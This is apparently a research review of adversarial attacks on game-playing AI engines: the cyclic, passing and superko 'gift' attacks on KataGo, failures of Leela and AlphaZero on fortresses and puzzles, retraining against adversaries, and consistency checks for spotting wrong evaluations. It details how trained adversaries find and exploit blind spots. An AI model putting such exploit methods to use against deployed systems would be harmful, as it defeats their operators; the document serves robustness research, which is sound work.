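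Suppose an engine misjudges 0.1% of ordinary positions and 95% of positions with a threatened loop. If one position in 100,000 has such a loop, the overall error rate is 0.101%, almost the same as without loops. If an adversary steers the games so that one position in ten has a threatened loop, the same engine's error rate rises to 9.6%.

A test of moves can also miss a wrong evaluation. In the fortress with the wrong-coloured bishop, every white move leads to a draw once Black's king is safe in the corner, so White can't make a mistake there, even if its network evaluates the position as a certain win. The tests of Leela left out positions where every move has the same result. They and the comparison with Stockfish also left out all of this ending, because their four-piece endings gave each side two pieces, and here Black has only a king.

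## Does deeper search correct a wrong reading?

In the solved chess endings, search corrected nearly all of Leela's mistakes, but KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary even when it searched deeply. Search can correct a wrong reading only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, and the network also guides the search.

### How the search divides its visits

At each position in the tree, the search gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest one. In simpler notation than Wang and colleagues use, the score is

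*V* + *αP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

*V* is the average reading below the move so far, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is. The rest is a bonus for exploring. *P* is the policy head's probability for the move, *n* is the number of visits to the move, *N* is the number of visits to all the moves in that position, and *α* is a constant that scales the bonus. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so with enough visits the search tries every move. When a line reaches the end of the game, the search uses the actual result instead of a reading.

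Suppose KataGo is evaluating a move elsewhere on the board that leaves its loop undefended. The opponent has one move that refutes it, and the policy head assigns that move a probability of 1%. For simplicity, we treat all the other replies as a single move with a probability of 99%, set *α* to 1, and start an untried move at the same average as the others. The network gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning after any of the other replies.

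The two moves have equal averages at first, so only the bonus matters, and the search tries the refuting move after 98 visits to the ordinary one. What happens next depends on how the network reads the positions that follow:

| Reading after the refuting move | Visits to that move, out of 1,000 | KataGo's average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1% for KataGo) | 902 | 11% |
| Wrong (99% for KataGo) | 9 | 99% |

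In the first case, the refuting move looks excellent for the opponent, so it gets all the remaining visits. KataGo's average drops sharply, and the search turns to moves that defend the loop. In the second case, the refuting move looks no better than any other, so its share of the visits stays at about 1%, which matches its probability. Ten thousand visits would give the same 99% average as one thousand, because averaging only removes errors that differ from one position to the next, and here all the readings share the same error.

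The search can still find the error deeper in the line, where the capture is close enough for the network to evaluate the position correctly. Suppose the opponent needs two more precise moves, each with a probability of 10%, and KataGo's reply before each of them has a probability of 50%. The share of visits that reach the end of this line is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one in 40,000. One more reply and one more precise move would make it one in 800,000. Even then, the search also has to refute KataGo's other replies along the way before the average evaluation falls.

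### An error that a few visits correct

The passing attack is at the easy end of this range. After KataGo passes, the adversary's pass ends the game, so the search reaches the actual result two moves ahead and doesn't need the network's evaluation.

The adversary won all 160 games in one test against KataGo without search, but only 15.3% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move. Part of that drop came from the way the adversary modeled KataGo, as a player that doesn't search. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search, it won 87.8% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16.

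### Millions of visits against the cyclic attack

KataGo's search helped much less against loops. The adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could easily be chance, but both are clearly below the first. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

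When KataGo's search grew about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits per move, the adversary's odds of winning fell from about 36 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1, roughly halving with each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, KataGo would need about 160 million visits per move to win half of the games, which would take at least 16 hours per move on the same computer. This is a rough extrapolation from two small samples.

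The win rates also overstate how much the extra search improved KataGo's judgement. Pelrine reviewed 50 games at one million visits, of which the adversary lost nine. In five of those losses, the adversary had trapped the loop in a won position, then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The researchers gave it those five positions again and had it simulate KataGo's search. It found a winning move in all five, needing between 10 and 100,000 visits of simulated search. Winning those games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

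### Ten lost positions, searched again

To measure KataGo's judgement more directly, the researchers took ten games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. They then repeated the search with more visits. Some moves were inconclusive, usually because they were threats that postponed the decision without changing it.

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
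|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search clearly helped, and half a million visits is practical for analysing a single position. But the positions probably make search look more effective than it was against the finished adversary. They came from an older version of the adversary, trained only against opponents using up to 256 visits, and Pelrine had chosen positions where the right and wrong moves were easy to tell apart.

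The researchers repeated the test on six positions in which the capture came three moves after KataGo's mistake, so a person who knew the trick would need to look only three moves ahead. A search of 5,000 visits solved none of them, 50,000 visits solved two, and 500,000 solved five. The last one needed more than one million visits, and 2.5 million were enough.

KataGo can miss longer traps even with far more search. Wang and colleagues picked five games at random from those the adversary had won against KataGo at one million visits, and gave KataGo one billion visits at its last chance to win each game. It chose a losing move in all five. At the speed of the home computer, each search would have taken more than four days. Because KataGo had already lost these games at a million visits, the positions are harder than a typical position with a loop.

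### Traps further from the capture

In the 25 games that KataGo lost with relatively little search, the adversary captured the loop an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. Pelrine and colleagues found an average of 8.4 moves in 25 games that KataGo lost with ten million visits per move. The difference is significant at the 5% level. It amounts to one more move by each side, which made the correct reading 20 times harder to find in the worked example above.

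Wang and colleagues suggest that the finished adversary had learned to set longer traps because it later trained against opponents that searched far more. Another possible explanation is that a deep search detects the short traps, so only games with longer ones end in a loss and enter the sample. Wang and colleagues think this effect must be small, since the adversary still won 76.7% of games in this setting.

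The adversary may have learned to set longer traps, but much of the increase in average trap length could have occurred without any learning. Six of the paper's 25 games with little search had a three-move trap, which KataGo solves with enough visits. Without those six, the average rises from 6.4 moves to 7.4, which is half of the difference between the games with little search and those with more. The other 19 games are 76% of the total, almost exactly the adversary's win rate at ten million visits.

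### Move 78

The best-known case of a strong engine missing an unlikely move predates KataGo and comes from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games. According to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive (Hassabis, 2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the fourth game. Then Lee, playing White, made a brilliant move at 78, AlphaGo answered with a mistake at 79, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

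Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of anyone playing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. The search formula gives a move with that probability about one visit in 10,000 if it looks no better than the alternatives. AlphaGo would therefore rarely have explored the move before Lee played it, as the Go player Uberdude also concluded in the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. This left AlphaGo with little earlier analysis to reuse afterwards.

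That explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not why it answered badly. Once Lee had played the move, its low probability no longer mattered, because the whole search started from the new position. 9to5Google quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo made the mistake at move 79 but didn't detect it until around move 87. In tweets reposted in us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* (2016), Hassabis said that the value network put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that this estimate fell sharply at move 87. So for eight moves, AlphaGo's search either missed Lee's best continuations or reached them and misjudged the resulting positions.

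A 70% estimate is much less extreme than KataGo's 99%, so the loss is weak evidence of an error. The delay between AlphaGo's mistake and the drop in its estimate is better evidence. The first estimate may have been fair, because the position was probably still good for AlphaGo before its mistake. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, a later engine, kept a comfortable lead in the continuation after move 78 when it reviewed the game. Engines of KataGo's generation still lost to loops, however.

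AlphaGo's play after the drop may also result from the search. Mile Gu, a physicist quoted by 9to5Google, said that when every reasonable move has a low chance of winning, AlphaGo prefers moves that turn the game around unless the opponent finds the one correct reply. If that reply has a low probability, the search visits it rarely and it barely lowers the average, so the move looks better than it is.

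David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, told reporters that it was hard to say where the gaps in AlphaGo's knowledge would be, because it had learned from self-play. According to beSUCCESS, he added that such weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone. AlphaGo's games against itself would seldom have included a move that its own policy considered so unlikely.

### A chess puzzle that needs a broad search

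A single forced win can change Stockfish's evaluation at once because its alpha-beta search doesn't average the evaluations of different lines. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) compared this search with Leela's on Plaskett's puzzle. When James Plaskett showed the puzzle to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, only Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, solved it.

White is behind on material but can force checkmate in 15 moves. White starts with two knight checks, then gives check with the bishop and lets Black capture the knight, which looks pointless until the checkmate at the end of the line. The original puzzle had a flaw that let Black avoid the checkmate, so the researchers also used a corrected version.

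Stockfish 14 solved the corrected puzzle after examining about 1.9 billion positions. In an earlier version of the study, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) reported that this took 24 minutes on an ordinary Intel processor. Stockfish also misjudged the puzzle at first. In the original version, after a shallower search, it scored the position at −3.62 for White and left the winning move out of its top five. It searches weak-looking moves less deeply, which delayed the discovery, but returns to them as the overall search deepens.

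Leela didn't find the checkmate in 60 million positions. These were its figures for three of White's possible first moves:

| White's first move | Policy probability | Share of visits | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight check on f6 (the solution) | 7.4% | 0.36% | 4.9% |
| Knight captures on e3 | 15.8% | 92.4% | 3.0% |
| Pawn becomes a rook on d8 | 3.1% | 0.53% | 5.9% |

The policy head's probability for the winning move was fairly high, so a low probability was not the main obstacle. The search formula alone doesn't explain how the visits were divided, since the capture on e3 had the lowest estimated chance of winning of the three moves. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to Leela's prediction of how long the game will last. Once every move seemed to lose, Leela's search concentrated on the one that would prolong the game.

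When the researchers played the first knight check for Leela, it found the checkmate after searching about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point. With only 0.36% of its visits going to the knight check, Leela would have needed to search about 1.5 billion positions in total to reach 5.5 million after that move. If the visits had followed the policy probabilities, about 74 million would have been enough, not much more than it actually searched. Leela's network therefore guided the search well on the later moves, but almost all of the search went to the wrong first move.

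Stockfish examines positions much faster than Leela, so the raw counts aren't a fair comparison. Maharaj and colleagues used the engines' speeds in a computer chess tournament to adjust for this, and estimated that Leela had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish relative to tournament conditions. Stockfish was far more efficient on this puzzle, but it is only one puzzle, and both engines have changed a great deal since. A newer Leela network might search the knight check more. Newer versions of Stockfish are not always better at such problems, as Uski's checkmate tests showed.

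### Which errors survive a long search

Search corrects errors best when the refutation is short, leads to a clear result, and consists of moves to which the policy head assigns reasonable probabilities. The passing attack and many mistakes in small chess endings meet these conditions. An error can survive if the refutation is long, its moves have low probabilities, or the network also misevaluates the positions along the way. The cyclic attack can combine all three problems, and in a fortress there is no refutation to find.

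Ordinary opponents mostly punish the first kind of error, so search adds hundreds of Elo points to an engine's rating. An adversary that trains against a searching engine gets no reward for traps that the search detects, so its training favours errors that the search doesn't correct.

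## Does training on the missed positions repair the network?

When search doesn't correct a network's error, developers can try to change the network by adding a missing fact to its input or by making the rare positions common in its training. Both methods had worked against other faults in Go engines before anyone discovered the cyclic attack.

### Ladders and the Flying Dagger

A ladder starts when a player puts an enemy group in atari, meaning it has one liberty left. The defender extends the group by one stone to gain a second liberty, the attacker fills one of the two, and this repeats in a zigzag across the board. Neither player has a real choice along the way. The group escapes if it reaches a friendly stone and dies if it reaches the edge, so the outcome can depend on one stone several dozen moves away.

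Ju and colleagues list ladders and loops among the long patterns that AlphaZero-style engines handle badly. KataGo avoids most of the difficulty with ladders because ordinary code searches for them before the position reaches the network. Tseng and colleagues describe the network's input as 22 yes-or-no facts about every point on the board, including whether the point is involved in a possible ladder. The network still has to evaluate the ladder, but it doesn't have to trace the ladder's zigzag path across the board.

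This repair suits ladders because a short program can work out whether a ladder succeeds. A program can also count a loop's liberties exactly, but no short program can work out whether the loop survives, because that depends on eyes, kos and the liberties of every group around it.

Early versions of KataGo also misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the developers manually added positions from it to the network's training. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games now start from custom positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. Tseng and colleagues trained their vision transformer without access to these positions, and it misplayed the same opening in its loss to the professional Ryan Li. The transformer was weaker than KataGo overall, so the comparison is informal, but it suggests that self-play alone doesn't reliably fix this fault.

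### A week on one problem

The *Igo Hatsuyōron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713. Many players consider its 120th problem, which fills the whole board, the hardest ever composed. In its main line, one side has a string of more than a dozen stones that cuts enemy groups apart but is in atari. Any player would normally capture such a string at once, but here capturing it at the wrong moment loses the capturing race around it. Engines trained on ordinary games misjudged the position badly.

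On the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, David Wu describes training KataGo on this problem for a week with 28 graphics cards. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games that preserved KataGo's general strength. One in six of the games on the problem began from the original position. The others began further along, in variations that people had analysed or that KataGo preferred.

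Wu gave KataGo no solutions or human evaluations. In each starting position, the program set White's bonus to the value KataGo estimated to be fair at the time. A one-point mistake could then decide the game and change the result from which the value head learned.

KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves that people had found in the problem only in the last few days of the week. It also found three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but KataGo's estimate was now a White win by one or two. In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that volunteers continued the training for months afterwards. According to the interviewer, KataGo had trained on the problem for about eleven months in total by February 2022, and the main line, which is strong analysis but not a proof, ran to 205 moves and left White ahead by one point.

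Some errors remained after the first week. In a few lines, KataGo's estimates were far too confident or too doubtful given how the line played out. In others, it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move. Training had therefore repaired most of the fault in one problem, but only by devoting most of the games to it. Wu saw a similar result on the 9×9 board. A few months of training on that board alone, including many positions that KataGo had misjudged, made it much better but left many lines with questionable evaluations.

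### Loops enter the training games

Wu began to train KataGo on cyclic groups in the same way in mid-December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that Wu had selected from the adversary's games, each containing a cyclic group. In a message quoted by Wang and colleagues, Wu describes spending hours on contrasting versions of the same position. The group might have more liberties in one version than in another, or a different number of eyes that looked false but were real. Without these contrasts, a network could have done well on the examples by evaluating every cyclic group as dead.

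KataGo had to learn the answers from self-play here too. Games that start with the loop already surrounded are more likely than ordinary games to end with the loop captured, and those results correct the network's evaluation.

The original adversary's win rate fell substantially over the next six months, and Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo eventually stopped losing to it. Go players online kept finding other loops that KataGo misjudged. Wu added those to the training as well, and the share of training games that began from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

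But the original adversary had learned to exploit an older KataGo, so it was an easy test for the new one. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move while still attacking loops.

### The adversaries adapt

Tseng and colleagues tested two later networks. One was KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on loops for a year and which the researchers estimate was superhuman with only 64 visits per move. They trained an adversary against successive versions of KataGo, and it won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It nearly always placed stones in the same shape inside the loop, while the original adversary's shapes had varied more. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had made many other attacks ineffective.

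In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. The adversary then won only 3% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers next took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against the May 2024 one. It learned to build larger, oblong loops and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

The table shows how much computation each side had used. An adversary's total includes the computation used by the earlier versions it was developed from. The last row reports a separate experiment, in which the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training an adversary.

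| KataGo network | KataGo's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before training on loops | 21,681 | 2,223 | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | 3,378 | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | 4,476 | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | 3,671 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 28,296 | 7,337 | 59% | 42% |

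(The estimate for the 2022 network is higher than the one Wang and colleagues gave, partly because it allows for the deeper search in KataGo's later training.)

The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse, because each network faced a different adversary, with a different amount of training. The weakness to large loops existed before the February 2024 positions were added. The adversary that built large loops also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the 27% won by the adversary trained for that network. The earlier adversary had not learned to exploit this weakness.

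Adapting the adversary to the May 2024 network took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. This figure applies to someone who already has an adversary from an earlier round. Wang and colleagues' original adversary took far longer to train from scratch.

People could also beat the retrained KataGo, though its training had made some attacks difficult for them. Kellin Pelrine copied the large-loop attack by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The attack with the fixed inner shape was much harder to copy. He needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the successful one relied on a move that threatened the loop while serving another natural purpose.

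### The gift attack

In February 2024, Wu also added positions from an adversary that didn't use loops. Tseng and colleagues had started it from an early version of the original adversary, which didn't yet rely on loops, to encourage it to explore. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, with 6% of that network's computation.

The attack exploits superko, a rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a second stone to a single stone of its own, and the adversary captures both by playing one stone. Superko forbids KataGo from capturing that stone in return, because doing so would recreate the position from before KataGo added its second stone. The adversary arranges the position so that this exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

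KataGo had trained under this superko rule, and its input marks every point where the rule forbids a move. The mark probably didn't help because it covers only the current turn. When KataGo offers the two stones, the rule doesn't yet forbid the recapture it will need two moves later. For ladders, but not for superko, the code works out how the sequence ends and gives the network the result. The researchers add that offering the stones would have gained KataGo nothing even without superko.

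Search was much more effective against this error than against loops, and the adversary's win rate fell sharply beyond 1,024 visits. The damage always follows the gift by the same small number of moves, whereas an attacker can lengthen the trap around a loop. The attack also works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to choose it but not enough to find what follows. Pelrine carried out the attack by hand when KataGo played without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

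After Wu added the positions, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The training worked against this adversary, but the researchers didn't train a new one to look for other versions of the gift. Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the error had probably gone unnoticed for some time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the selection of positions, which had been done by hand. They started with the 2022 KataGo and its original adversary, trained KataGo to beat the adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each round of its training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

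KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against each adversary at 256 visits per move, though it rarely reached 100%. It could also still beat the earlier adversaries, whose games remained in its training data.

The ninth adversary then beat the ninth version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. KataGo never trained against this last adversary. Judging by the earlier rounds, it would have learned to beat it with relatively little compute, since the nine defensive stages took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacking stages took 5,114. Finding the next attack takes most of the compute, and defenders need that compute too if they want to find it first.

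The ninth adversary could have owed its success to the eight rounds before it, so the researchers trained two others that had never met the intermediate versions of KataGo. Each began from a version of the original adversary:

| Starting point | Total GPU-days | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, before it relied on loops | 1,401 | 81% | 4% |
| Finished version | 2,434 | 91% | 5% |

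Both attackers ended up attacking loops, even the one that started without them. They still won some games against KataGo at 512 visits when they used no search, so they didn't win simply by looking further ahead.

The best evidence that the nine rounds helped is the low win rates at 4,096 visits, compared with the original adversary's 97% against the unprotected KataGo. But progress in this kind of training is unpredictable. The original adversary did not find an attack that worked against deep search until late in its training, so a new adversary that has stalled may still find one, and the ninth adversary's results show that such attacks existed.

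The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits each, the unprotected network beat the final version in 66% of games, a difference of about 107 Elo points, although the final version was still clearly superhuman. By contrast, the mixed network of Ju and colleagues handled loops better than their convolutional one and also played better in general. It won 60.9% of 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

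### Why each repair leaves gaps

The adversaries in the nine rounds differed mainly in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it. Some used a tiny inner group, some a large one, and some added one to three kos. A person would hardly notice these differences, because the defence is always to capture the inner group before the opponent captures the loop.

Tseng and colleagues define a full repair as one that makes the engine "human-robust". An engine fails this standard if an observer who knows where it is about to go wrong could hand those moves to a person of ordinary skill, and that person would consistently and knowingly get a much better result. None of the retrained engines met the standard, since an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time.

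The share of training games devoted to loops is unlikely to be the main limit. Wu started a few tenths of a percent of games from positions with loops, and the nine-round experiment used 18%, yet both left weaknesses that a new adversary could find. Each round of the experiment had many games but only one new adversary, which tended to create one kind of loop. The networks seem to have learned to judge the kinds of loop in their training games without learning the general rule.

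In Go Magic's undated interview, Wu calls the underlying problem unsolved, even though KataGo now judges most of the known positions correctly. He blames the number of combinations. The result of a capturing race can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, the sizes of their eyes and any kos between them. Three or four groups may be involved at once. If ten such factors had four possible values each, there would be about a million combinations, and ten thousand examples would cover at most 1% of them.

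KataGo judges most ordinary capturing races well, even though they have nearly as many combinations as loops do. It has played an enormous number of these races, but what it learned from them doesn't carry over reliably to loops.

Wu's assessment is compatible with the adversaries' high win rates because it describes positions that people have collected, while an adversary searches for others that KataGo still misjudges. Even if KataGo misjudged only one loop in a hundred, an adversary that could build that loop in every game would win most of its games.

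Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go engine. Researchers would need a more efficient way to produce varied attacks, since training the adversaries was the bottleneck. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training an engine against a population of different players, or letting it keep learning while an opponent searches for a weakness. An engine that kept learning wouldn't need to be trained against every attack in advance, but it might lose some games before it adapted.

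### Penrose's chess positions

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the same kind of repair in chess. *Diversifying AI* uses 53 positions, including two puzzles by Roger Penrose, variations on them, and other fortresses. In the best-known puzzle, White has only a king and four pawns against a king, queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But the pawns shut in Black's queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. White's pawns could capture either rook, but that would open the pawn wall and lose the game.

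AlphaZero, with one million visits, correctly estimated the result of only 3.6% of the positions. Its network evaluated the best-known puzzle as a win for White, and search changed the estimate to a loss. When half of its self-play games started from these positions and a second set of hard puzzles, without the solutions, its score rose to 96%. The network then correctly evaluated the best-known puzzle as a draw, both before and after search.

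The researchers reached 100% by also starting some games with the fifty-move count already at 20, 40, 60 or 80 of its 100 half-moves. The draw was then much closer, which probably made it easier for the network to connect the blocked position with the result.

These scores are for positions that AlphaZero had practised. To see how far the learning carried over, the researchers held back 17 positions in two different ways:

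| Positions held back for the test | Correct estimates |
|---|---|
| 17 chosen at random, so training included similar ones | 88% |
| Penrose's best-known puzzle and all its variations | 12% |

After training on a puzzle, AlphaZero could evaluate a new variation of it, but training on other fortresses hardly helped with an unfamiliar family of fortresses. KataGo's difficulty with new kinds of loops looks similar. Both chess tests were small, though, and used a training setup that needed less compute and produced a weaker player.

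The 3.6% starting score may also exaggerate the improvement. Elsewhere in the paper, an AlphaZero with the same amount of search but the full training setup scores 41% on the same positions. The gap may come partly from the better training and partly from the scoring, because the researchers used two different margins for counting an estimate as correct. A rise from 41% to 96% would still be large.

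Programmers can also write code for fortresses, much as KataGo's developers did for ladders. Crystal, the modified Stockfish that came closest to the true result in the April 2025 game, includes code that detects them. With two minutes per position, Crystal solved 54% of the set and Stockfish 15 solved 42%. With 20 minutes, Crystal solved 58% and Stockfish 57%. Crystal also discards fewer lines during its search, so the fortress code may not account for all of its lead.

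### A team of different players

All of these repairs depend on someone knowing which positions the engine misjudges. *Diversifying AI* tries to avoid this in its main experiment by training ten players with different styles. They share one network, and an extra input identifies the player. One player trains only to win, while the other nine also earn a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the most similar player in the team. A limit stops them from playing badly just to be different.

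The researchers didn't train the team on any of the puzzles. For each puzzle, all ten players searched separately, and a rule used their search results to choose one player's answer. These were the scores with 100 million visits:

| Puzzle set | Single AlphaZero | Team, with one answer chosen by the rule | At least one player correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose puzzles and fortresses | 45% | 50% | 55% |
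| Other puzzles chosen to defeat engines | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| Hard puzzles from a computer-chess forum | 66% | 78% | 84% |
| Hard puzzles from the website Lichess | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The team did better on every set, but on the Penrose set its advantage was only about two positions out of 53. The player trained only to win scored 50% there alone, so choosing among ten players added nothing. Different styles may help more when a puzzle requires an unusual move than when every player misjudges extra material in the same way.

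The last column is higher partly because ten players have more chances to guess correctly, especially on the Penrose set, where the answer can only be a win, a draw or a loss. But the team also found some real solutions that the rule failed to choose. The rule could use only the players' own search results, which could show as much confidence in a wrong answer as in the right one.

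## Can a wrong reading be recognised when the true answer is unknown?

The repairs worked on positions that people already knew an engine misjudged. For nearly every position on a full-size board, nobody knows the correct result, and a reading of 99% looks the same whether it is right or wrong. So researchers have looked for signs of error that can be detected without knowing the correct result.

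### Positions that must have the same value

Two readings can contradict each other even if nobody can check either one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) test for such contradictions by comparing readings of positions whose true values must be related in a known way, such as being equal. If the readings don't fit that relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

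Leela was tested with four checks, using 400 visits per position. Rotating or reflecting a chess board doesn't change the position's value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, because only pawns and castling give the board a direction. Swapping the two players' positions doesn't change the value either. If a player has only one legal move, the value is the same before and after that move. The value should also barely change when the engine plays the move it considers best.

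On Leela's scale from −1 to +1, a gap of 0.5 is the difference between an even position and one where a player expects to score 75%:

| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

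The rotated boards were artificial, while the other positions came from a database of real games. Large gaps were rare everywhere, but some were enormous. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent, but slowly. With eight times as many visits, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so each doubling removed roughly 30% to 47% of the remaining failures. Fluri and colleagues also found large gaps in Stockfish's evaluations, although its scale isn't directly comparable with Leela's.

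Random sampling rarely finds the worst failures, so the researchers replaced it with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly alters the positions with the largest gaps. At 1,600 visits, gaps above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of randomly chosen boards and in 0.08% to 0.2% of the boards from three runs of the algorithm. The algorithm found fewer small gaps than random sampling did, presumably because it selects for large ones.

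Every gap of this size proves that some reading is wrong about perfect play, so these checks give practically no false alarms. But they miss an error that is the same on both boards. For example, a network that reads the fortress with the wrong-coloured bishop as a win for White can read the colour-swapped position as a win for Black, and the two readings agree. A Go board has eight orientations, and KataGo averages its policy over them by default, according to Wang and colleagues. An error in reading a loop of stones can survive this averaging, because the loop is present in every orientation.

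The recommended-move check would have revealed the error too late in the games KataGo lost to the cyclic attack. KataGo's reading typically stayed above 99% through its losing mistake, so the two readings would have differed sharply only shortly before the capture, when the estimate plummeted.

Training an engine to pass such checks may not help it pass others. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to forecast events, and prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite so that the two probabilities would add up to 100%. Serious failures of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of questions, but serious failures of another check, which reworded the question, rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. These were small tests of a very different kind of system, so they are only weak evidence about game engines.

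### A test for loops

Wang and colleagues studied the internals of KataGo's network using pairs of boards, one with a closed loop and one with a broken loop. These pairs would also work as a consistency check. The network's readings of the two boards should be almost equal, but many versions of KataGo gave very different ones. A tester could conclude, without playing out either board, that the network had misread at least one.

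This check needs more human judgement than the ones in chess. The rules guarantee that rotating a chess board without pawns or castling doesn't change its value, but a Go player has to work out that breaking the loop doesn't change the value of the position. Someone also has to suspect that loops affect the engine's evaluation. Very few boards from ordinary games contain a large loop, and on those that do, very few changes would break it, so random changes to random boards would almost never produce a pair with the loop intact on one board and broken on the other.

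### Adding stones that make no difference

A program can search for pairs of equivalent Go positions if another engine is used to check that they are equivalent. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, took positions from real games and added one stone, or one of each colour, inside territory that a player already controlled. Their program kept a new position only if the chance of winning, as estimated by a strong version of KataGo with 800 visits, changed by at most 10 percentage points. It then looked for cases where the engine under test had evaluated the original position correctly but was wrong about the new one by at least 50 points.

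The researchers tested four engines without search on 99 games. Adding one stone could produce such an error in 99% of the games for KataGo, 90% for Leela Zero, 92% for ELF OpenGo and 100% for CGI. When the error had to be at least 70 points, the figures were 86%, 70%, 65% and 100%. KataGo is by far the strongest of the four, but one stone could produce these errors in more games for KataGo than for Leela Zero or ELF.

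These percentages are the share of games in which the program found at least one error. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average. KataGo's network evaluated about 6,000 positions per game in the search for a 50-point error and about 45,000 in the search for a 70-point error. The errors are therefore rare, but a program can find one in almost any game.

Lan and colleagues also let KataGo search, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

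| KataGo's visits | Games with an error after one added stone | After one or two added stones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% |
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% |

Fifty visits is very little for KataGo, and the trend suggests that far fewer of these errors would survive a normal search.

Three amateur players reviewed 100 of the examples, drawn from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 of these, and agreed about the rest after discussion. When the added stones made an engine choose a bad move, the players could always see that the move was bad if the engine had not used search, but in only 70% of cases if it had.

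Wang and colleagues object that the positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the stones, so the changed position looks as if KataGo itself chose a pointless move. They add that an attacker who could choose the opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. The objection is serious if the method is meant as an attack, but less serious if it is meant as a test, because an ideal evaluator would read these positions correctly too.

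The move history explains some of the errors. Lan and colleagues noticed that the engines relied heavily on the last move to choose a reply. They averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of each position, with the same stones but a different last move. This reduced the share of games in which one added stone led to a bad move from 84% to 58%. Changing the move order is also a consistency check, because the order rarely affects the value of a Go position.

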